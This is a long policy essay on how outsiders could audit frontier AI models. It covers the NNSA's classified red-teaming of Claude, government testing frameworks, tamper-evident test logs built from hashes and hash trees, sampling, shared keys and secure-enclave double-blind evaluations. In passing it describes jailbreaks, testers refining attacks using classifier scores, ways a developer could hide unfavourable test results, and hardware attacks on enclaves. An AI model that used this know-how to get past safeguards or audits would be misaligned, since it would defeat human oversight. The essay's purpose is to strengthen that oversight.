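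New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It also leaves the decision about outside evaluators mostly to the companies. Government testers work under separate agreements.

In the newest federal voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, the companies that signed pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

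Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to agree on their access before they know what they will be checking. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who reads only the documents it selects. It could also give the auditor its models' raw reasoning, unredacted reports and private interviews with staff, and let the auditor tell the public when the company refuses a request.

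## Government testing and classified results

An AI company can hire auditors to check most of its claims about its models, but few auditors could tell whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon. If a model describes how to make part of a bomb, a grader has to know the right answer to tell whether the description is correct or confidently wrong, and in the United States that answer is often classified. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons in its own category, Restricted Data. Most classified information becomes secret when an official decides it should be, but Restricted Data is secret from the start and stays secret until the government releases it.

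The questions and grades are sensitive too. A list of questions written by weapons designers would show which problems they find hard. If a model gives two different values for the same quantity and an expert marks one correct, anyone who sees the grade learns the value. Redaction therefore works less well here than for biology transcripts, where a company can often cut the instructions and leave the grade. A company can also hire its own virologists, since a lot of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in published research.

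Paraphrasing let the Navy share some of Magic with Kimmel, but it is not much help with a weapon design, because the content itself needs protecting and an accurate paraphrase may reveal it.

### How the NNSA tested Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The NNSA later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025.

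So government experts attacked the model and judged what they got, inside a secure system. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* includes none of the questions, answers or scores from that work, and does not say whether any Anthropic employee saw them. After a year of red teaming, the two sides started on something they could share:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing weapons and not about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that Anthropic's team could read.
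2. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or benign in roughly the way a spam filter labels email.
3. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic made changes and the two sides repeated the cycle.

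The artificial prompts helped both sides because the NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

Anthropic then published the results. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic began running it on some of Claude's real traffic and said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

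These figures describe the classifier and don't show whether Claude 3 Sonnet knew anything useful about building a bomb, the question the NNSA had spent a year investigating.

### How good is the classifier?

The published percentages show roughly how many of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. If it missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and those misses were 3.8% of all prompts, then about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). That means roughly 220 of the 300 prompts were harmful and only about 80 were benign. The classifier missed about a dozen of the harmful ones.

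Eighty benign conversations is a small sample for a claim about false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of benign conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 80.

This matters because real users are very unlike the test set. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every thousand nuclear conversations is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 1,000 benign ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged conversations would be harmful.

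Anthropic found that when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the live classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was switched on. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic gives no error rates for real traffic.

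The harder problem is that the test may have left out some topics, because the NNSA could put only shareable material into its list and examples. If a topic was too secret even to hint at, the classifier would not have learned to look for it, and the artificial prompts would not have tested for it. Only someone with access to the secret could discover the gap. The NNSA could check by running its own classified prompts through the classifier in a secure environment, and it may have done so.

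### Who can get a clearance

A scientist who wants to check the NNSA's work can apply for an American clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor doing secret work for an agency, sponsors the application and shows that the scientist needs access. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers and talk to people who know the applicant. An official then decides whether to trust that person with secrets at the level requested. The Department of Energy grants its own clearances for nuclear weapons data, the highest of which is Q.

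Getting a security clearance can take months, and longer for people who have lived abroad or have many foreign contacts. An evaluator who applies only after a company finishes a model will probably be cleared too late to test it before release.

Only US citizens can hold clearances, with rare and limited exceptions for foreigners who have skills the government needs. This excludes many AI researchers, including many at American AI companies. Current users of illegal drugs are also ineligible. Debts or close relatives abroad can lead to a refusal, but not automatically.

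The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a security clearance, and courts seldom review the reasons for a refusal. The government can also take a clearance away. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The order also suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. An evaluator whose business depends on clearances would have to consider the risk of losing them before publishing something the White House would dislike.

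### The American and British institutes

Most government testing of AI models doesn't need nuclear secrets. In the United States, a small center in the Commerce Department has been responsible for much of it. The center began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department.

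In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results. The American institute also set up a task force with the Defense and Energy Departments and other agencies, which have their own experts with security clearances. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute and gave it the lead on unclassified evaluations. Tests that depend on state secrets still need an agency like the NNSA.

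Unclassified testing lets the company and the government share much more with each other. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both governments' red teamers direct access to the scores from its safety classifiers. Testers could use the scores to refine an attack instead of guessing why the last one had failed. During critical periods the two sides were in touch every day. Anthropic thought this kind of sustained work uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would.

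*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the American center has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. The center also lacks a permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that the administration could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

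The British institute could be a useful check because it answers to a different government, but it may not get to test American models as early as it has in the past. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that it is unknown whether current American policy still allows companies to share models with foreign governments.

### The order and the export controls of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump extended classified testing to hacking by signing an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told several departments to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which succeeded the Army and Navy units that produced Magic, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Officials share the assessments with developers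 and researchers "as appropriate," so a company has no guarantee of seeing why its model was designated.

The order also called for a voluntary framework, due within 60 days. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners." The government would help choose those partners, who would get the model before everyone else. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license for new models.

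Ten days later, on 12 June, the government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The nonprofit group Protect Democracy, which is suing for records about the framework, describes the events in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive. The bureau later let an undisclosed group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls completely on 30 June. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted.

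The classified benchmarks seem to have played no part in the decision, since they were not due until August. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the decision as "entirely arbitrary," made without formal tests or agreed thresholds. A report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, apparently triggered it. Transformer also thought it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

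Two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, said that by July the government was choosing who got early access to new models, a decision companies had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, since the government can control who gets a model first without formally approving its release. But after what happened to Anthropic in June, a company might reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse.

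### A framework the public cannot read

The administration finished the framework around 1 August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration also would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Leaked terms, described in press reports that Protect Democracy cites in its brief, include a 30-day review in a high-security environment, with a log of everyone who uses the model and restricted access for the company's own employees. These restrictions might prevent theft or tampering, but they could also stop the company's safety staff from fixing a weakness while the government looks for others. The framework does not apply to open models, which anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported this exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’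 models*.

Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The government sent 132 pages of records that month, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly." The two sides also reached an agreement in September about producing documents, but the government declined to hand over the key ones in a letter of 30 October, as The Information reported in early November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

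Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the letter and the index that came with it. The government withheld 30 records, 60 pages in all:

- The framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations and legal advice.
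- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government identified as its record of the legal authority for the framework.
- Twenty-eight messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access. The government said it had drawn these names from confidential customer lists.

The third reason is fairly convincing, because a company's customer list is ordinary commercial information and might also help an attacker choose targets. The national security claim for the framework is harder to accept, because in August an unnamed White House official defended keeping it private by saying that the government doesn't have to broadcast things just because they "are unclassified." The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified the document afterward. No court appears to have ruled on the claim yet.

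The government also said that it could not release any part of the 60 pages. The seven pages of rules probably contain some details that would be safe for an adversary to read, such as how long a review lasts or whether a company can appeal. Admiral King would have preferred to publish nothing in 1944, but he still listed the paragraphs of the Navy Court's record that had to stay secret.

### Does the nuclear work justify classified testing?

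The strongest argument for classified testing is that the government has expertise that companies lack. Anthropic could not have written the NNSA's list by itself, or known which of a model's answers were accurate enough to be dangerous. The work also shows that an agency can help a company without sharing the underlying secrets. Anthropic got a working classifier, and other developers can build one if they cooperate with the NNSA.

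The usual objection, that outsiders can't repeat the tests, is true of the year of red teaming. This is a weakness because experts make mistakes and can disagree about how much an answer would help. The NNSA could reduce the problem without describing a weapon by publishing how many questions its staff asked, how many experts graded each answer, how often the experts agreed, and whether the model did better than a person with a search engine. British weapons scientists could also regrade a sample of the answers, because the United States and Britain have shared nuclear weapons information under an agreement since 1958.

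Anthropic could flag suspicious conversations using only the shareable list, without reading the full results, but the list would be much less useful for working out which training documents had taught the model something dangerous, or whether the next model was worse. The company might need a few cleared employees for that, and they would be unable to explain their decisions to most of their colleagues. The same problem could arise with the National Security Agency's cyber benchmarks, although secrecy would be harder to justify there. Many skilled hackers work outside government, so a company could often check a finding itself if officials told it what the finding was.

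The most serious objection is that classified results could be used politically, though there is no sign of this in the nuclear work. Anthropic took part voluntarily, and the NNSA's findings did not decide whether it could sell a model. Officials would be far more tempted to misuse a secret threshold that affects who gets a model and when. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that this administration has already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Protect Democracy is a party to the lawsuit and not neutral, but any government could use a classified score against a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove the score wrong.

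The nuclear example therefore supports keeping the questions, answers and detailed grades secret, but not the rules. Telling the public which agency runs a test, what happens to a model that fails and how a developer can object reveals nothing about bombs. If officials had cited a classified result on 12 June, Anthropic would have had ninety minutes to respond to evidence it might have had no right to see. A security-cleared reviewer from outside the administration could at least have checked that the result existed and supported the decision.

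## Keeping records that a later auditor can trust

Late in 1943 Captain Safford, who had run the Navy's codebreaking unit at the time of the attack, searched for a message he remembered from December 1941. He believed that on 4 December the Navy had intercepted the "winds" signal for a break with the United States, and that a translation had gone into the folder of evidence for the Roberts Commission. He could not find a copy. He was still certain in *Statement Regarding Winds Message* (Safford, 1946), where he told the congressional committee that "we knew it meant War."

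He was almost certainly wrong. *West Wind Clear*, a documentary history published by NSA (Hanyok and Mowry, 2008), concluded that Tokyo sent no such signal until after the attack had begun. But the argument lasted for decades, largely because the Navy's records could not show whether somebody had destroyed the message or it had never existed. An auditor who asks an AI company about a missing test result could easily face the same uncertainty.

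### Six missing papers

On 26 September 1944 Safford listed the copies he thought should exist: the original teletype, a duplicate, two Navy copies of the translation and two Army copies. The list is among the papers with the War Department's *Memorandum for Colonel Corderman* (1944). He believed that a vice admiral or his aide had one of the Navy copies. A note in William Friedman's papers, which NSA later released, likewise claims that one copy was in a Navy safe and that somebody had collected and destroyed the rest, but nobody ever produced the surviving copy.

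The Army had its own files, and a team of five searched them that autumn but found nothing. This is fairly good evidence against Safford, because a cover-up would have needed people in both departments. It did not persuade his supporters, since both departments were under investigation and had similar reasons to hide a warning.

Safford also had an explanation for the missing Army copies. He had heard from Friedman that General Marshall ordered them destroyed. Carter Clarke traced the story in 1945, and Hanyok and Mowry list its sources. Friedman had heard it from Colonel Sadtler, who had heard it from Colonel Isaac Spalding, who said he had heard it from Colonel John Bissell. Bissell denied it and remembered only that somebody had destroyed a draft of a message about sabotage.

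### What happened to number 7001

Safford's unit gave each translated Japanese diplomatic message a number in a series called JD-1. Number 7001 was missing, and Safford thought it had belonged to the winds message.

Safford wrote in his September list that a dummy sheet between 7000 and 7002 bore the words "#7001 - Cancelled." Six days later he told the Army Board that the number was "missing and unaccounted for," and his testimony as quoted in the Board's Top Secret report does not mention the sheet. Captain Philip Kinney, who answered for the codebreaking office, thought the number might have belonged to a message from 3 December or to one from days or weeks earlier, but nobody knew why it had been cancelled.

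The neighboring numbers are more helpful. Number 7017 went to a message that the Navy had translated by 3 December, so 7001 was probably in use before the morning of 4 December, which Safford finally settled on as the time the signal arrived. The evening of 3 December, which he gave in some earlier testimony, fits slightly better, but if clerks assigned the numbers in order, they must have used another sixteen before midnight. A naval officer who indexed the series in November 1945 also found other cancelled numbers. Clerks had cancelled some as duplicates and skipped others.

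So 7001 is weak evidence for a missing message. But the file alone did not show that, because a sheet marked "Cancelled" with no reason given looks the same whether a clerk made a mistake or an admiral ordered a cover-up.

### Why two panels believed Safford

The Army Board and the Navy Court had some good reasons to take Safford seriously. He had founded the Navy's codebreaking unit, and other codebreakers respected him. Alwin Kramer, who handled the unit's translations, told the Navy Court that he had seen a teletype with the phrase for the United States on 3 or 4 December. Sadtler told the Army Board that Admiral Leigh Noyes, the Navy's communications chief, had telephoned him on the morning of 5 December to say, "Sadtler, the message is in!" Noyes was too busy to give him the exact wording.

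Neither panel questioned Safford very hard, although General Russell got one damaging admission. When he asked where Safford had found the Japanese phrases in his evidence, Safford said he had taken them from Tokyo's November instructions and combined them with what he remembered. He was therefore reconstructing the message from a description of what it was supposed to contain. The Board's report still treats the message as genuine.

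Admiral Hewitt had better evidence in 1945. Kramer was now less sure of what he had seen and could not remember any mention of the United States. The two watch officers whom Safford had named, Francis Brotherhood and Allan Murray, denied bringing in such a message. Brotherhood did remember a false alarm on the evening of 4 December, when the Federal Communications Commission, which monitored foreign broadcasts, reported a weather forecast that turned out to be the wrong one. This probably explains the call to Sadtler the next morning. Hewitt found no evidence for the message except Safford's word, and added that it would have told Stark and Kimmel nothing important that they did not already know. (Safford complained that Hewitt's lawyer had tried to get him to change his testimony.)

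Hanyok and Mowry add several reasons to doubt Safford. Tokyo had specified phrases for its spoken broadcasts and single repeated words for its Morse broadcasts, but he remembered the phrases being sent in Morse. He also changed his mind about when the message arrived and which station had heard it. Japanese radio staff questioned by the Americans after the war disagreed about the hour of the real signal but agreed that nobody had sent it before the day of the attack. American monitors heard "west wind clear," the phrase for Britain, hours after the bombs fell.

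The two historians describe Safford's evidence as partly "fabrication," but that seems too harsh. He told Russell where the words came from, and a forger would have had little reason to do that. The congressional committee's view that he was "honestly mistaken" fits better.

Safford's mistake was hard to disprove because the Navy's radio stations routinely burned old logs. The station at Winter Harbor in Maine destroyed its logs in the middle of 1942, and the station at Cheltenham in Maryland burned its 1941 records in December 1942. The Army Board, however, wrote that the logs had been destroyed "within the last year," which made the timing look much more suspicious. Copies of many Cheltenham papers had gone to Washington. A colleague of Safford's searched the station logs on microfilm for him and found no winds message.

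Even the surviving originals were not secure. In 1960 Ralph Briggs, a former Cheltenham radio operator then working at a Navy records center, wrote on the log sheet for 2 December 1941 that his intercepts from 4 December were missing and had included the winds message. His claim revived the controversy when he made it public years later. A record is much less useful if anyone with access can add to it nineteen years later.

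### Fixing a test record on the day

An AI company could avoid the trouble over 7001 with an ordinary numbered log. The testing software would assign a number before each test starts, then add the time, the model version, the questions, the answers, the grade and the grader's name. Nobody could delete a number. If staff cancelled a test, they would enter the reason under its number, and if they corrected a grade, they would add a new entry and keep the old one. In surveys like Anthropic's on Opus 4.6, the first answers are also worth keeping along with the revised ones.

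But the company controls the log and could rewrite it later. A cryptographic commitment makes that detectable. The company runs the log through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short code, or hash, of fixed length. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash. The company publishes the hash and keeps the log secret. Years later, an auditor can hash the log again and compare the result with the published hash.

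Anthropic has already done this with some dangerous material. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, over 99% of which had not yet been fixed. The team withheld the details but published hashes of fifteen reports and working attacks. It promised to release the documents after the software's owners had had time to respond, and no later than 135 days after the date of each report.

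An outsider must also know when the hash was published. Anthropic put the hashes on its own website and, according to a note at the bottom of the page, edited the page two days later to update the list of authors. There is no reason to doubt the note, but a company that can edit the page can also replace a hash, so someone else, such as an evaluator, a regulator or a newspaper, should keep a dated copy.

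Someone can guess a short record from its hash. If an entry contains only "pass" or "fail," anyone can hash both words and see which result matches the published hash. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to each entry before hashing it. It must then give the auditor the string along with the entry so that the auditor can check the hash.

### Checking one transcript out of eight

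Suppose a company has eight transcripts of a model answering questions about biological weapons. If it makes one hash of the whole archive, an auditor has to see all eight transcripts to check it. A hash tree lets the auditor check one transcript without seeing the other seven.

1. It hashes each transcript, which gives eight hashes, H1 to H8.
2. It joins neighboring hashes and hashes each pair. H1 and H2 give H12, H3 and H4 give H34, and so on, which leaves four.
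3. It does the same again and gets two, H1234 and H5678.
4. It joins those two and hashes them to get a single hash, called the root, and publishes it.

An auditor who wants to check transcript 3 needs the transcript and the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. She hashes the transcript to get H3, then combines H3 with H4 to get H34, H34 with H12 to get H1234, and H1234 with H5678 to get the root. If her result matches the published root, the company has not changed transcript 3 since publishing the root. The check doesn't reveal what is in the other seven transcripts.

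The method works well for large archives because doubling the number of transcripts adds only one hash to each check. Checking one transcript in a million takes twenty hashes. Web browsers already rely on hash trees to check public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

The company should publish the number of entries along with the root, so it cannot later claim there were fewer. It should also put each day's root into the next day's log. If it then rewrote an old entry, every later root would change too.

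### How many entries to check

An auditor who cannot read everything can read a random sample. If 1% of the entries are false, each entry she picks has a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all 300 entries in a sample are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. So a sample of 300 will include at least one false entry about 95% of the time, and this holds roughly whether the archive contains ten thousand entries or ten million.

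Rare problems are much harder to find. If only 0.1% of entries are false, the same sample will include none of them about 74% of the time, and the auditor would need about 3,000 entries to get back to a 95% chance of finding one. If a company altered a single entry out of 10,000, perhaps the one in which the model gave working instructions for a weapon, she would have a 3% chance of picking it. She should therefore read every entry near a danger threshold and sample the rest at random.

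She must also choose the sample herself, after the company has published the root, because a company that knew her choices in advance could falsify everything else. She can use the tree only to check that an entry is unchanged. To find out whether the entry is false, she has to check it against something else, such as a second expert's grade of the answer or a repeat of the test.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to give the regulator at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. Five samples are enough to show what a test was like, but if 1% of the entries were false, a sample of five would reveal the problem only about 5% of the time.

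### Two keys out of three

A hash can prove that a record existed, which would have settled most of the argument about Safford's message, but somebody still has to keep the record because a hash cannot recover a lost transcript. The usual way to keep dangerous transcripts is to encrypt the archive, store copies in several places and carefully control the key.

A single custodian might leak the key, lose it or refuse to use it. Giving each of three people a complete copy makes loss less likely but leaks more likely. Requiring all three to cooperate does the reverse.

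In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, had to annul its online election because one of three trustees lost his part of the decryption key. All three parts were needed to decrypt the result, according to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* on Schneier on Security. For the rerun, the association adopted a system that needed only two of the three, according to Turner, writing for a technology news site.

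Suppose the key is the number 5. A straight line starts at height 5 and rises by 3 at each step, so it passes through 8, 11 and 14. The first holder gets the 8, the second the 11 and the third the 14. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 5. One holder alone cannot, because a line from any starting height could pass through that holder's point. Real systems use very large numbers and a random slope.

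The table assumes that each holder has a 10% chance of leaking a share and a 10% chance of losing it or refusing to use it, independently of the other holders.

| Who can open the archive | Chance of a leak | Chance that nobody can open it |
|---|---|---|
| A single custodian | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three together | 0.1% | 27.1% |

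Two out of three is the only shared arrangement that improves on a single custodian in both columns. But the holders have to be independent. An AI company, its subsidiary and an auditor that relies on the company for most of its income might all refuse at once. A better arrangement would give one share to the company, one to an outside evaluator and one to a regulator or court. The company could still help either of the others open the archive, but it could not block them when they agreed.

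Companies would reasonably object that two outsiders could then read their trade secrets without permission. One compromise would be to use a separate key for each entry, so that opening one transcript doesn't open the rest, and to set out in writing beforehand what justifies opening one. The archive should also leave out the model weights, which an auditor of test records rarely needs.

### What a commitment cannot prove

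A company can publish the hash of a false record. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their hashes prove nothing about what is in the files and that "they could be empty." If a grader wrongly marks a dangerous answer as harmless, an auditor can use the hash to check that the record hasn't changed, but not to detect the mistake. Proving that a particular model produced a transcript also takes other kinds of evidence.

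A hash also cannot reveal a test that nobody logged. A company could run an evaluation ten times and record only the most reassuring result. Anthropic's fifteen hashes cover successes that the team chose to mention, but not the runs that found nothing, which a reader would need to work out how often the model succeeds. The team wanted to show that it had the flaws, not how rare they were, so this is not a criticism of the hashes.

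Numbering tests before they start makes it harder to leave out a bad result, provided people cannot run tests outside the system. An auditor can also compare the log with data the company keeps for other reasons, including records of computing time. If these show ten runs of an evaluation and the log shows one, somebody has to explain the other nine. This works best for large automated tests, because an expert who tries a few dangerous questions through an ordinary account would barely show up in the computing records.

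An old trick is to make many secret predictions and later reveal only the correct one. A company could do the same by committing to two risk assessments, one reassuring and one alarming, and later revealing whichever suited it. The auditor can prevent this by insisting on access to every commitment in the series.

### What companies and evaluators keep now

The law requires AI companies to keep some of this material. Under California's SB 53, a developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the unredacted information for five years. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. But a description is much less useful than the transcripts, because an auditor cannot use it to regrade the results.

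The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further, requiring developers to record specific tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The amended Act seems to have dropped this requirement. None of these rules requires a company to number its tests, publish a hash or leave a copy with anyone else. Companies also say little publicly about how long they keep the transcripts of their most dangerous tests.

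Evaluators often have good records by default. Inspect, the free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, automatically logs each run, including the questions, answers and scores. But these logs are ordinary files, and whoever ran the test can edit or delete them. Adding a hash tree would take very little computing time, since a laptop can hash thousands of transcripts in seconds.

Evaluators also have a reason to want AI companies to keep fewer records. Some customers have agreements that a company will not store their prompts or the model's answers. Such an agreement helps an evaluator keep its test questions secret and out of the next model's training data, but it leaves the evaluator with the only copy of the results. If the two sides later disagreed about what the model had said, nobody could check. The company could delete the text but keep a hash of each exchange, made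 with a random string that the evaluator keeps. The questions would stay secret, and the company could prove it if the evaluator altered a transcript.

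## Verifying a result without seeing the secret data

An auditor can use a hash to check that nobody has changed a test record, but somebody still has to read the record to learn the result. In some cases a machine could read it instead. Suppose a developer claims that its new model correctly answers fewer than 20% of an evaluator's 200 questions about biological weapons, which means 39 or fewer. Each question has a short answer that a program can check, such as a number or the name of a chemical.

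The developer will not risk leaking the model's weights, and the evaluator will not risk its questions getting into the next model's training data. Both would accept an arrangement in which they and the public learn only whether the claim is true.

Today the evaluator would usually send the questions to the developer, which would agree not to store them, but the evaluator could not check whether the developer kept this promise.

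### How a secure enclave would test the claim

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a program on data its operator cannot read and certifies which program ran. It is a fairly ordinary processor or graphics chip (GPU) with secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that needs only small changes to fit this case:

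1. The two sides agree on a short program. It puts the 200 questions to the model, compares the answers with the answer key, and prints "yes" if fewer than 40 are correct and "no" otherwise. Each side reads the source code, builds the program and hashes it. They should get the same hash.
2. One side rents a machine with an enclave. As it starts, the chip hashes each layer of software, creates a temporary key to encrypt its memory, and creates a public key that outsiders can use to send it secrets.
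3. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and the public key. Both sides check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hashes with their own. If somebody had added a line that copied the questions to the developer, the hash would be different and the evaluator would stop here.
4. The developer encrypts the model and the evaluator encrypts the questions and answer key, so that only the enclave can decrypt them.
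5. The enclave runs the program.
6. The chip signs a certificate that links the hashes of the program, the model and the questions to the result.
7. The enclave releases "yes" or "no" with the certificate and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

If both sides publish hashes of their secrets beforehand, neither can later pretend to have used a different model or different questions. A company might do the same with its test logs.

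The procedure assumes that both sides can read all the code, but a developer's code for running its model is often a trade secret too. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the developer hide parts of it, as long as software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include ordinary mathematical operations and exclude anything that could send data out.

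### Prototypes and pilots

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working version at the University of Cambridge and described it in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in an Amazon enclave that had no GPU, and gave the model 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while a GPU without an enclave produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. If the 200 answers came to 100,000 tokens, they would take about 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU.

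Schnabl and colleagues say the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but by their prices it costs about 48 times as much. The lower figure matches an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, since the enclave itself only about doubled the price. Newer GPUs have built-in enclaves, and Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's estimate that these slow the work by less than 5%.

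Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge also had to store the model's weights at lower precision to fit them into memory. The lower-precision copy scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full-precision model on a GPU, although the GPU version could also take in longer texts. On most tests a lower score would hurt the developer, but a developer who claims that its model can't do something dangerous benefits from testing a weaker copy, so the evaluator should insist on the full model. The team's enclave can certify that the copy came from the full model, but not that it is equally capable.

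In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, tried a GPU enclave with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows from a biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Reaching agreement would probably take much longer with real secrets. The 2026 report still lists legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

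Google DeepMind announced the first pilots with real secrets on both sides on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model, one of Google's smaller models. The nonprofit AVERI used reserve questions from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, among other subjects, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

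AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them, so much more than one bit of information left the enclave. Using human graders was sensible because automated grading is unreliable for judging whether a long answer about weapons would help anyone. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge the pilot's weaknesses. Rewriting all of Google's code with public functions would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys. An enclave is supposed to spare the evaluator from trusting the developer, but here Google supplied the model, the uninspected code and the data center, and its own services signed and verified the enclave's report. There is no sign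 that Google abused this control. Another company's cloud would have been a better choice, though Google would then have had to trust a competitor with its weights.

### Attacks on enclaves

It matters who runs the data center, because the operator has access to the hardware. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. That seems too confident. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory and extracted a key that Intel's chips use to sign their reports. An attacker with that key could certify a program that never ran. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats its H100 protection does not cover.

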